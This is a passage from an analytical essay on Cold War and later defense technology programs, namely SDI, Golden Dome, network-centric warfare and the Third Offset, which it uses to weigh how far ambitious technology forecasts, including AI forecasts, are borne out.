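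Parnas's claim was about confidence in the software, and he did not say that it was bound to fail. People who disagreed with him often argued against that stronger claim. For example, *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replies that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas's answer was that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Researchers have since gone far beyond that, but a proof only establishes that a program does what its specification says. The specification for SDI would have had to describe a Soviet attack correctly, and nobody knew what one would look like.

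The official Eastport Study Group concluded in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the software was within reach. Others sided with Parnas. Lin (1985) argued in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for the shield might be impossible. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment saw a significant risk that the system would fail catastrophically in its first, and presumably only, battle.

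A good reply to Parnas comes from the Phase I goals. He judged the software against Reagan's goal, which required Americans to trust the shield with their lives. A defense that only has to make a Soviet planner hesitate needs less trust. But supporters who make this argument have to give up the promise that made the program popular.

### Parnas on AI as the remedy

Some people hoped that AI would solve the software problem, and Parnas addressed that hope in one of his essays. He distinguished two meanings of AI. The first was any use of computers on problems that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but it used ordinary scientific methods, and he found nothing general in it that he could apply to missile defense. The second was the rule-based programming behind expert systems, which DARPA was then funding. He called this approach "dangerous"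 because the rules people give when asked how they solve a problem are inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers keep adding rules for cases the old ones don't cover, until nobody can predict what the program will do.

David Parnas noticed that everyone who praised expert systems cited the same one, the program that configured DEC's computers. He had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare, and he thought ordinary software engineers could have written a better one. SDI also had no human expert for such a program to copy, because nobody could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably pick out the warheads. AI, he wrote, "offers no magic technology to solve our problem".

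Parnas's complaint about the rule-based AI of 1985 does not apply to today's systems, which learn from examples, but his point about missing information still stands. A learning system could train on radar and infrared data from American tests and on simulated attacks, but it would lack examples of the decoys that matter, which are the ones an enemy has kept hidden. His point is about missile defense in particular and gives no general reason to doubt that AI will improve at tasks where people can test it as often as they like.

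### Claims that ran ahead of the results

One of the proposed weapons was the X-ray laser, in which a nuclear bomb would explode in space and make a bundle of thin rods emit beams of X-rays at enemy missiles just before the blast destroyed the rods. The laser's main advocate was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the work was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, including work on the X-ray laser, thought this was badly wrong. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it.

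A year later Teller told senior officials that one desk-sized device might eventually be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff objected again, and resigned his post in October 1985. The dispute became public in 1987. That spring, Bloembergen and colleagues, who had no part in it, called the X-ray laser a research program with much of its physics and engineering unsettled, and said that nobody had proved a militarily useful version possible. This was more than three years after Teller's claim of an "engineering phase". The X-ray laser never became a weapon.

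In 1983 and 1984, the Army ran the Homing Overlay Experiment, four tests of an interceptor designed to destroy a warhead by crashing into it, a method called hit-to-kill. Years later, members of Congress worried that the Army had rigged the tests. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits, to mislead the Soviet Union, and had never told Congress. But it also found that the plan did not affect the results of the first two tests and that the Pentagon dropped it before the third. In the fourth test, in 1984, the interceptor hit the target, guided by its own infrared sensor.

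The Pentagon had made that target easier for the sensor to see, and did not tell Congress that either. The auditors thought the step reasonable, given the engineers' uncertainty about the sensor, and concluded that the Army had not misrepresented the test. That seems fair. Still, a hit on a brightened target proves only that an interceptor can steer itself into a warhead it has found. The physicists of 1987 thought that finding a warhead an enemy has tried to hide was among the hardest problems in the scheme.

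The auditors were harsher about some later tests. Aviation Week (1992) reported their charge that top SDI officials had publicly exaggerated the results of four out of seven key flight experiments. The officials disputed most of this. The same year, the auditors looked at Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each able to find targets on its own. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) describes how officials used simulations to assess whether the system would protect the country if engineers could design, build and deploy it so that it worked as planned. The simulations indicated that it would. But Congress mainly needed to know whether engineers could build such a system, and the simulations could not show that.

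### The money and the end

Through fiscal year 1993 the government spent $30.4 billion on the program, including the Energy Department's share. Of that, $7.9 billion went to sensors, $7.4 billion to interceptors and other weapons that destroy by impact, and about $5.2 billion to beam weapons.

SDI's supporters blame Congress for the lack of results. Appropriations averaged 29 percent less than the administration had requested, and Cooper (1992), then the program's director, argued in *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget* that the latest cuts ruled out deployment by 2002. GAO, in its 1993 history, faulted officials instead. Congress cut the request by 20 to 36 percent every year, but officials kept planning and starting projects as if the full sum would arrive, when by the third or fourth year they should have expected less.

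The Pentagon's cost estimate for Phase I fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion by November 1989. Part of the drop came from a redesign with fewer and cheaper parts, and part came from changes to the models that produced the estimates. Brilliant Pebbles was one of the cheaper ideas because it eliminated the large orbiting "garages" that were to house the earlier interceptors. GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990) concluded that the program would not be able to support its scheduled decisions on developing or deploying any part of Phase I.

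Meanwhile the goal kept shrinking. In 1991, after the Cold War, President George H. W. Bush told the program to prepare for limited strikes from any source instead of a massive Soviet attack. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced "the end of the Star Wars era", renamed the organization and put defense against shorter-range missiles first. The program still had a budget of $3.8 billion a year, so its goals had been cut more than its spending. General James Abrahamson, an earlier director, had said that Americans could do almost anything technical if they decided to. Lin concludes that after tens of billions of dollars the program had not led to the deployment of any defensive weapon.

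### What survived

Lin's sentence is accurate about SDI's own plans, but defenders of the program can point to three weapons in service today that its money and engineers helped develop. In 1993 the renamed organization was developing an upgrade to the Patriot air defense missile and a new system called Theater High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD. One of the two interceptors then competing for the Patriot upgrade became the PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it. THAAD uses the same method and entered service in 2008, seven years later than planned. The long-range interceptors that the United States has kept in Alaska and California since 2004 also destroy their targets this way.

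It is less clear how much credit SDI deserves for hit-to-kill technology. The Army's hit-to-kill tests began in 1983, before the SDI organization existed, and GAO traces the better sensors and computers behind them to research in the 1970s. SDI took over the Army's work and paid to continue it. A more modest program would probably have done the same, perhaps sooner, since SDI spent more than a sixth of its money on beam weapons that never worked.

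These weapons also do a smaller job than the one Reagan described. PAC-3 and THAAD protect a base or a city against a limited number of shorter-range missiles. They avoid much of Parnas's objection because crews can fire them at real target missiles, use them in real wars, and report the faults to the engineers. Part of the capability SDI promised did arrive, after a decade or two and at a much smaller scale, which is left out when skeptics say that "Star Wars" produced nothing. But PAC-3 doesn't prove that the 1983 goal was sound, because defending against a few incoming missiles is very different from defending against 8,000 warheads.

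Other defenders claim that SDI succeeded without producing a weapon, by putting pressure on the Soviet Union. Reagan's White House called it "a main inducement for the Soviets to negotiate for deep cuts". Moscow did take SDI seriously, but at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 the program stood in the way of an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev demanded that the United States keep SDI in the laboratory, Reagan refused, and the two men went home without the very large arms cuts they had been discussing.

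The following year Gorbachev dropped the link and signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, while SDI research continued. This may mean that the pressure had worked, or that Soviet scientists had persuaded him the shield was no great threat. The Soviet economy was failing for many other reasons, so the effect of one American research program is hard to isolate. If the claim is true, SDI affected the balance of power because an opponent believed in a capability that did not exist. The promise would then have worked as pressure, but that is no evidence that engineers could have fulfilled it.

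### Golden Dome

In May 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a new national shield that would again include interceptors in space. He said it would cost $175 billion, be ready in about three years, and have a success rate close to 100 percent. Lin uses this cost and schedule as his example of the planning fallacy.

Rockets are much cheaper to launch than they were in the 1980s, and computers are vastly better, but analysts cited in Albon (2025), *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, point to the number of interceptors as the main expense. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half and spends most of that time out of reach of enemy launch sites. A modern solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes, so the defense must keep a great many interceptors in orbit to have one within reach at any moment. Wilkins (2026),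 in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society panel's figure of at least 1,600 interceptors for a single solid-fuel missile. He multiplies this by some 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors. That is probably too high, because the same orbiting fleet could cover launch sites in different parts of the world. Still, each missile an enemy adds at the same site forces the defense to add hundreds of interceptors.

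Cost estimates for Golden Dome vary widely. According to Novelly (2026), *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that it would cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimated $3.6 trillion over the same period. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, rejects the budget office's figure and says he will stay within $185 billion. The estimates must differ partly because they cover different systems. Guetlein's staff first briefed the budget office only five days before a Senate hearing on September 29, so the office made its May estimate without having seen the design.

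At that hearing Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards", and asked who would be protected and who would not. Golden Dome's stated aim does seem to have narrowed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the shield is meant to guard against a strike on the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states. SDI took eight years to narrow its aim in a similar way, compared with less than a year and a half for Golden Dome.

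An Army general said in August 2026 that Golden Dome's first large tests had checked software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Given what Parnas wrote, that is a sensible place to start, but testing the links is much less demanding than testing the system against an attack. The program's funding is less certain. All of it so far has come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. Reconciliation provided $24.4 billion in 2025, and the administration wanted almost all of this year's $17.5 billion request to come the same way. By August the program had committed 90 percent of its funds, and Guetlein gave the warning in the title of Novelly (2026), *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*.

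Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that in November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee deeply cut the Golden Dome request in a draft bill and said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success. That same week, with half of the three years gone, the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was going ahead on money already committed.

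## Did the Revolution in Military Affairs and network-centric warfare fail?

While SDI's engineers worked on stopping nuclear missiles, Soviet generals were worrying about American non-nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the Pentagon had started work on Assault Breaker, a concept for attacking tank columns far behind the front. A radar aircraft would spot the moving vehicles, computers would pass on their positions, and missiles would release smaller guided munitions over them. Soviet theorists called this combination of sensors, computers and long-range weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex". These weapons threatened the Soviet plan for a war in Europe, which depended on larger numbers and on sending in fresh waves of troops behind the first.

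In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that such weapons would make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011), a study by the Washington think tank CSBA, includes his statement.

### Marshall, Krepinevich and the Gulf War

Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon group that studied long-term military competition. He noticed that Soviet officers were thinking harder than American ones about what the new American weapons would do. His office concluded that spending more on these weapons would be useful partly because it would worry the Soviets further. Around the end of 1990, he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right.

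Krepinevich finished his assessment in July 1992, and CSBA published it in 2002 as *The Military-Technical Revolution*. He agreed that a military revolution was under way, but he did not think new technology was enough to produce one. He defined a revolution as a change in how armies fight that happens when new technology, the weapons that use it, new ways of fighting and new kinds of units come together. His main example was the period between the world wars, when Germany worked out better than France how to organize and use tanks. He expected the new revolution to raise military capability by "as much as an order of magnitude or more" over the forces of the previous ten to twenty years.

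The 1991 Gulf War seemed to confirm the revolution in military affairs. Coalition ground forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours. Krepinevich, more cautious than many observers, called the war a glimpse of the revolution and compared it to the 1917 battle of Cambrai, an early demonstration of what tanks could do. The United States had taken nearly six months to connect its systems, had still used only a fraction of their potential, and had trouble finding mobile Scud missiles. The Iraqis had also neglected many simple steps that would have made the attack harder, and he expected future enemies to take them.

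Marshall was vaguer about timing. In 1992 he thought the change could take another one or two decades. In 1995 he told senators that his office was investigating "the hypothesis" of a military revolution over the next twenty to fifty years, according to *Signs of a Revolution* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1995). Because that range extends to 2045, the forecast is very hard to prove wrong.

Much bolder versions soon followed. In 1996 Admiral William Owens described a "system of systems" that could find, track and destroy targets anywhere in the world. An analysis from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, attributes some of the excitement to a misunderstanding. Marshall had meant that precision strike was one revolution in a long series, but people outside his office took it for *the* revolution. They began to talk as if technology would remove the "fog and friction"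 of war, the uncertainty and mishaps that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz considered part of its nature.

### The network-centric chain

In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka published "Network-Centric Warfare: Its Origin and Future" in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. They borrowed their model from business, where some companies had used information systems to react much faster than their competitors and shut them out of the market. Cebrowski and Garstka thought an armed force could "lock out" an enemy in the same way.

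Garstka and David Alberts later described the theory as a chain of causes. A well-networked force shares more information, which improves the information and gives everyone the same picture of the situation. With that picture, commanders decide faster and units coordinate with each other without waiting for orders, which Garstka and Alberts called self-synchronization. These changes "dramatically" increase the force's effectiveness.

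Suppose a helicopter crew sees enemy tanks on a road. With ordinary radios, the crew reports to its headquarters, which relays the report, and the nearest artillery battery may not hear about the tanks until they have gone. With a network, the battery and an infantry company in the next valley both see the tanks on their screens at once. The battery fires while the infantry blocks the road, and the enemy has to deal with both attacks before he has had time to understand them.

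For that to happen, the tanks must be real, both units must read the screen the same way, their commanders must let them act on their own, and the enemy must be one who loses if he is slow. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, a short summary of the doctrine, describes it as a matter of "human and organisational behaviour" more than technology. But in the framework that the Pentagon developed to test the theory, every link is positive, so more information always improves awareness, and no link represents overload or deception.

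Cebrowski and Garstka also borrowed Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's cost grows in proportion to its size while its potential value grows with the square of the number of nodes. Alberts, Garstka and Stein's *Network Centric Warfare* (1999) gives the derivation. Each of N fax machines can send to N − 1 others, so there are N × (N − 1) possible exchanges. With 100 machines there are 9,900 possible exchanges, and with 200 there are 39,800. If every exchange is worth the same, doubling the network makes it about four times as valuable.

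Alberts and his co-authors wrote that most of the possible exchanges would never take place, and that a few dense clusters would account for most of the value. If each unit in an army has a use for messages from only ten others, 100 units have 1,000 useful exchanges and 200 units have 2,000, so the value only doubles, as the cost does. In 2006 Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued in *IEEE Spectrum* for an intermediate rule, N × log N, which would make a network of 200 about 2.3 times as valuable as one of 100. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a 1998 reply to Cebrowski and Garstka, the Marine colonel T. X. Hammes answered the square law with a mock law that complexity grows with the cube of the number of nodes and reliability falls as complexity rises. He offered no derivation, but Cebrowski and Garstka had not shown that firepower or victories follow a square law either.

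### Fighter pilots with and without a data link

The best measurements come from air combat. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a jam-resistant data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that any other plane on the network has detected. The comparison covered more than 12,000 training flights, in fights ranging from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. An AWACS radar plane guided the "Blue" side in every case, and the "Red" side's capability stayed the same.

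| Red aircraft "killed" for each Blue aircraft lost | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

By day, Blue pilots with voice radio lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 they shot down. With Link 16 they lost about 12.

The Air Force had not explained why, so the Pentagon asked RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the military, to find out. Daniel Gonzales and three colleagues published the answer in 2005 as *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*. Over the radio, a controller can report about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. A four-against-four fight involves nine aircraft, counting the AWACS, so reporting them all on one channel takes thirty seconds. By then the first reports are useless, because a jet's position is already a guess after ten seconds. The pilot must also picture each report while listening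 to the next one. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each of which can carry one aircraft's position, and it shows the positions on a screen.

Pilots told Gonzales and his colleagues that they used the saved time to plan and attack. The wingman, whose job had been to protect the lead pilot from unseen enemies, could now attack as well. One fighter could chase an enemy toward others waiting with their radars off. This is close to what the theory calls self-synchronization.

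The kill ratios are solid evidence because the sample was large and the two groups had one main difference, but the explanation for them is less secure. Nobody had recorded what the pilots knew or decided during the flights, so Gonzales and his colleagues relied on formal interviews with two pilots, conversations with four more, and a computer model of the opening of a single fight. The model gave a position report full marks if it was less than a second old and a quarter marks if it was up to ten seconds old, so a faster link was bound to score better. The researchers called their analysis "not fully conclusive because of lack of data". The Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski had directed, sponsored the study, and Garstka was the project monitor. The Air Force had produced the kill ratios earlier, so the sponsorship is a reason to be careful about the explanation more than the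 numbers.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond air combat. In the fight RAND modeled, AWACS radar covers the entire battle and the enemy has no buildings or crowds to hide in, conditions that few ground wars share.

RAND looked for the same effect on the ground. In May 2003 the Army's first Stryker brigade, a new kind of unit with wheeled armored vehicles and digital networks, trained against a mock enemy at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. RAND compared it with a light infantry brigade without digital networks. The Stryker brigade had a significant information advantage and fought more effectively, according to Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says*.

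This is much weaker evidence than the flights. The Air Force changed the F-15s' data link but not the aircraft. GAO described the Stryker brigades as "an entirely new design", so the Army had changed the vehicles and the organization as well as the network. Soldiers who arrive in armored vehicles would probably do better than soldiers on foot even if their radios were the same. One brigade in one exercise is also a small sample. The study does support the claim that a networked brigade knew more than one without networks, but it doesn't show how much the network contributed to the brigade's success.

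### A war game with a scripted ending

In the summer of 2002 the military tested its new concepts on a much larger scale. Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game set in 2007, mixed live forces with computer simulation and cost $250 million, according to StrategyPage (2002). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side.

Van Riper expected the Americans to strike first, so he struck before them. He attacked a fleet of 16 American warships and amphibious vessels, as OODA Loop describes, and sank much of it in the war game. He had sent his orders by motorcycle courier instead of radio, which left the Americans little to intercept. The organizers then restored the ships and continued. They made Van Riper's side turn on its air defense radars, where American aircraft could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at approaching troop planes. He gave up his command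 about halfway through. On August 12 he wrote a memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), complaining about the limits on his "free play" and how they could distort the verdict on the new concepts.

Bringing the ships back was reasonable, because thousands of real troops were waiting to take part and would have learned nothing if the game had ended in the first few days. The mistake was limiting the enemy afterwards and still treating the game as a test. In its own review, the command acknowledged that it had constrained free play so that the American side would win, as Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* points out.

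Millennium Challenge showed how an enemy could get around the first link in the chain by avoiding radio, which left the network little information to share about that enemy. A game cannot prove that a real fleet would have sunk, but this one is also a reason to distrust official claims that exercises had confirmed the new concepts.

### What commanders saw on the way to Baghdad

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the real test of network-centric warfare, and the force reached Baghdad in three weeks. American vehicles carried satellite transponders, part of a system called Blue Force Tracking, that showed their positions on screens throughout the force. In an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications, Garstka claims a tenfold to hundredfold improvement in the ability to share information and adds that the network did not need to be perfect.

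But Garstka also admits that the picture of the enemy was much less clear than the picture of American units, which he blames on the two being on different networks. Better integration would have helped, but it would not have removed the main difficulty, which is that friendly tanks report their own positions while enemy crews try to hide theirs.

Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, who commanded a tank battalion in the 3rd Infantry Division, told *Technology Review* in 2004 that he had almost no information about the defenders when his battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates southwest of Baghdad on April 2, 2003. The bridge was one of the most important positions in the campaign. That night he learned from an intercepted message that one Iraqi brigade was coming, but three arrived, with 25 to 30 tanks and thousands of men. His battalion held the bridge because of its tanks, training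 and air support, so the victory doesn't fit the network-centric explanation.

Advocates had a better example in Afghanistan. In late 2001 American special forces on the ground passed exact positions to aircraft overhead, some of them very old, and the Taliban government fell within weeks. Another article from AFCEA attributes this power to networking the old aircraft with special forces, not to any new aircraft. However, when al-Qaeda fighters dug into the Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002, the Americans pointed every available sensor at a battlefield of about ten kilometers by ten. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied the battle, reported that the sensors found fewer than half of the enemy's positions before ground troops ran into them.

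### The insurgencies and Future Combat Systems

About 140 American troops died in Iraq before President George W. Bush declared an end to major combat on May 1, 2003. More than 4,000 died afterwards, many of them from roadside bombs. Lin thinks the insurgency showed the limits of high-tech superiority.

Hammes had warned of something like this five years earlier. He divided the network into three "grids", one that finds targets, one that decides and one that shoots, and argued that an enemy needs to defeat only one of them. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali fighters hid among civilians and brought large numbers of rocket-propelled grenades into the city without the Americans noticing. The fighters' response to an October raid surprised American commanders, and by Hammes's count 19 Americans died. Hammes also complained that after seven years of watching Iraq, the United States still did not know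 where Saddam Hussein kept his weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 it invaded to remove them and found no stockpiles. Hammes, like the network's advocates, had apparently assumed the stockpiles existed.

The Army, meanwhile, was spending heavily on Future Combat Systems, a planned family of new armored vehicles, drones, robots and sensors on a single network. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* links the program to network-centric warfare. The vehicles were to be much lighter than the roughly 70-ton Abrams tank so that the Army could fly them to a war quickly. The designers accepted thinner armor because they expected crews to see the enemy first and either avoid him or destroy him from a distance.

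The network could not show soldiers where bombs were buried. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the Future Combat Systems vehicles, because he doubted that better information could make up for less armor and thought the design had not absorbed the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army ended the program that year after spending at least $19 billion, though it kept some of the work. The program is the clearest failure in this history. It was partly an engineering failure, since the network and the vehicles were behind schedule and the vehicles kept getting heavier, but the idea that information could replace armor came from the theory of network-centric warfare.

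### Biddle and McMaster

Biddle attributes the victories of 1991 and 2003 partly to force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, and not only to networks and precision weapons. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that since about 1918 the armies that survive modern firepower have used much the same methods. They spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and combine infantry, tanks and artillery. Defenders prepare positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. An army that does this well loses far fewer men even to very advanced weapons, while each improvement in the enemy's technology makes an army that lacks these skills more vulnerable.

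Biddle first made the case in a 1996 article about the Gulf War, in which about 240 coalition soldiers were killed in action, fewer than one in every 3,000. He examined the battle of 73 Easting on February 26, 1991. Bad weather kept most aircraft away, so American tanks and armored vehicles did nearly all the fighting. One cavalry troop under Captain H. R. McMaster destroyed dozens of Iraqi armored vehicles in 23 minutes without losing a soldier.

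Iraqi troops had piled loose sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in. The sand revealed the tanks' positions and did not stop shells. The Iraqis also had no proper outposts to warn them of an attack. When analysts corrected these mistakes in a computer simulation of the battle, American losses rose sharply. Losses also rose when the analysts removed American advantages such as thermal sights, which see through dust and darkness. Biddle concluded that the lopsided result required both the new technology and the Iraqi errors. He and his colleagues reached a similar view of the 2003 invasion, when Iraqi troops again prepared bad positions and shot poorly, and their commanders left most of the bridges standing.

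One battle is weak evidence for a theory, and weeks of bombing had worn down the Iraqi army before 73 Easting. But Biddle's explanation, unlike the network-centric theory, predicts that the same equipment should do much worse against an enemy who hides and digs in well. The battle in the Shah-i-Kot valley fits this prediction.

McMaster, whose own victory was often cited as evidence of the power of American technology, also criticized the theory. His 2003 paper for the Army War College, *Crack in the Foundation*, disputed the assumption that American commanders would have near-certainty about the battlefield. Enemies disperse, mix with civilians and deceive, and sensors cannot detect many of the things a commander most needs to know, such as what the enemy intends and whom the local people support. Though he did not oppose the technology, he worried that people who expect near-certainty will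 plan for smaller forces and keep fewer troops in reserve, and so have nothing to fall back on when they are wrong.

The two criticisms are easy to confuse. Biddle disputes the explanation of past victories. Someone could accept everything he wrote about Iraqi errors and still expect a perfect view of the next battlefield, which McMaster says will not come.

### The defenders and Ukraine

In partial defense of the RMA, the CSET analysis argues that Marshall never thought technology was enough. It quotes his view that the revolution comes "only when new concepts of operation develop" and, often, new organizations. About a decade after his assessment, Krepinevich wrote in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* that it was "probably premature" to conclude that the revolution had arrived, even after a series of stunning American victories.

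That defense works better for Marshall's office than for Cebrowski. Even Krepinevich had suggested in 1992 that future forces might strike at the enemy's "central nervous system" from the start, without first defeating most of his troops. But he also listed decoys, weather, tunnels and moving targets as things that could defeat the sensors. Cebrowski still sounded confident in the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, where he pointed to "profound increases in capability and performance" and called recent progress in Afghanistan and Iraq most encouraging.

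Another defense is that the United States never really carried out the idea. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Christian Brose blames Washington for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on newer versions of old ships and aircraft when it should have bought faster links between sensors and weapons. He is partly right, but Future Combat Systems was designed around a network from the beginning and still went badly.

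The war in Ukraine has given defenders of the revolution in military affairs their best argument. American war games in the 1990s often assumed that advanced armies would fight future wars at long range, each with its own reconnaissance-strike complex. Barry Watts could still write in CSBA's *Precision Strike* that "this is not what has happened," because for two decades few other countries built one. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both been finding targets with drones and satellites and hitting them within minutes. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, sees drones as the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s. He cites an estimate by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, that drones account for two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. A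 simple drone costs about $500, and ten of them can stop a $10 million tank.

So Ogarkov may have been right about the weapons, although their low cost would have surprised him. The advocates of a quick, decisive victory were wrong, at least for a war in which both sides have the weapons. When troops can see and hit anything in the open, the enemy has to spread out and dig in, and the front in Ukraine has moved slowly for most of the war. Biddle argued in 2023 that the fighting looked more like the world wars than a revolution. Drones have become much more important since then, but researchers whom Wirtz cites still found them more effective alongside artillery, which suppresses air defenses and forces infantry to take cover.

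Wirtz tests the doubts that the strategist Colin Gray raised in 1996. Gray expected opponents to adapt, and to copy the technology faster because so much of it was commercial. He also warned that a force that depends on information is vulnerable if the enemy cuts off that information. Wirtz finds Gray largely right. In his view, the reconnaissance-strike complex became a reality for the United States, but it came to look less capable of winning wars by itself. In the October 2026 podcast *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2026) were still discussing whether a revolution is happening now, and whether it is only about drones and AI.

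### What failed and what became routine

Two of the promises failed. The technology has not lifted the fog of war. The clearest evidence is from Iraq in 2003, when American commanders could track their own vehicles across the country but did not know how many brigades were about to attack a bridge. The technology also did not deliver quick, decisive victories, except against armies that were badly prepared for it.

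Much of the equipment, though, is now ordinary. American and allied fighters routinely carry Link 16, ground vehicles report their positions by satellite, and guided bombs, a small minority of those dropped in 1991, are the normal choice. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution later scored the predictions of the 1990s one technology at a time and found a mixed record, with computers doing best. Future Combat Systems was never fielded, but most of the sensors, data links and precision weapons were, and the United States had them almost to itself for twenty years and still lost in Afghanistan. The RMA is therefore more useful to an AGI skeptic for doubting claims about what AGI will change than for doubting claims about what it will be able to do.

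## Was the Third Offset Strategy a passing fashion?

By 2014 the American near-monopoly on precision weapons was ending. While the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defenses that could inflict heavy losses on American forces trying to reach a war in Asia or Europe. The Pentagon responded with the Third Offset Strategy. It is the most recent of the programs that skeptics cite, and like Strategic Computing it had AI at its center.

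Offsetting an enemy's advantage means answering it with something different instead of matching it. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who led the Third Offset, said in an April 2016 speech in Brussels (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*) that the United States would never try to match its opponents "tank for tank, plane for plane, person for person". In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the United States and its main allies in Europe. President Eisenhower thought matching them would cripple the economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons. That threat became less believable as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, and from the mid-1970s the Pentagon turned to precision weapons and stealth.

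Work presented these as two successes he meant to repeat. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) are more careful in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study sponsored by the Pentagon's history office. Nobody in the 1950s used the term "First Offset". And since the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, nobody can prove that either offset would have stopped an invasion. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who supported Work, called the story a "myth" that gave people permission to think differently.

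### Hagel's list and Work's network

Work was a retired Marine artillery colonel who had spent most of the 2000s at CSBA, the think tank that published Krepinevich's assessment of the military revolution. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley published a report on preparing for war in "the robotic age". That month a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had helped to develop stealth aircraft, appeared on YouTube. Kaminski described nuclear weapons and precision weapons as two uses of one "offset strategy". After watching the talk, Work named his own strategy the Third Offset.

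Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the initiative on November 15, 2014, at the Reagan Library in California. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) gives his priorities as robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3-D printing. He did not list AI by name. Brimley said the next few months would show whether "this rhetoric translates into budgetary reality". CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) recounts that President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days after the speech. Work on the initiative continued under the next two secretaries.

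In Brussels, Work was more specific than Hagel had been. He described a "battle network" made up of sensors that find things, a command system that decides what to do about them, and weapons that act. His example was the defense of Britain in 1940. Radar and lookouts spotted the German bombers, underground command posts worked out where to send the fighters, and Spitfires and Hurricanes attacked. Work wanted to put AI and autonomy, which he called the "technological sauce" of the Third Offset, in all three parts. Software would sort the data and react to threats too fast for people, while people made the larger decisions, including any decision to kill. Breaking Defense compared this combination of people and software to a centaur.

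Brookings lists the five areas Work wanted to develop: learning machines, human-machine collaboration, devices such as exoskeletons that assist soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and better autonomous weapons. He told his Brussels audience about software he had seen in Silicon Valley. It had searched millions of social media posts and found pictures of a Russian missile launcher near where Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, a missile trail rising from the same spot, and the launcher crossing back into Russia.

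Work knew the history of AI promises and said that AI "always seems to be just around the corner". He thought this time was different because the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had told him that AI had turned the corner. He could also point to Google's AlphaGo program, which had just beaten a champion at the board game Go in four games out of five, several years before he and his colleagues had expected.

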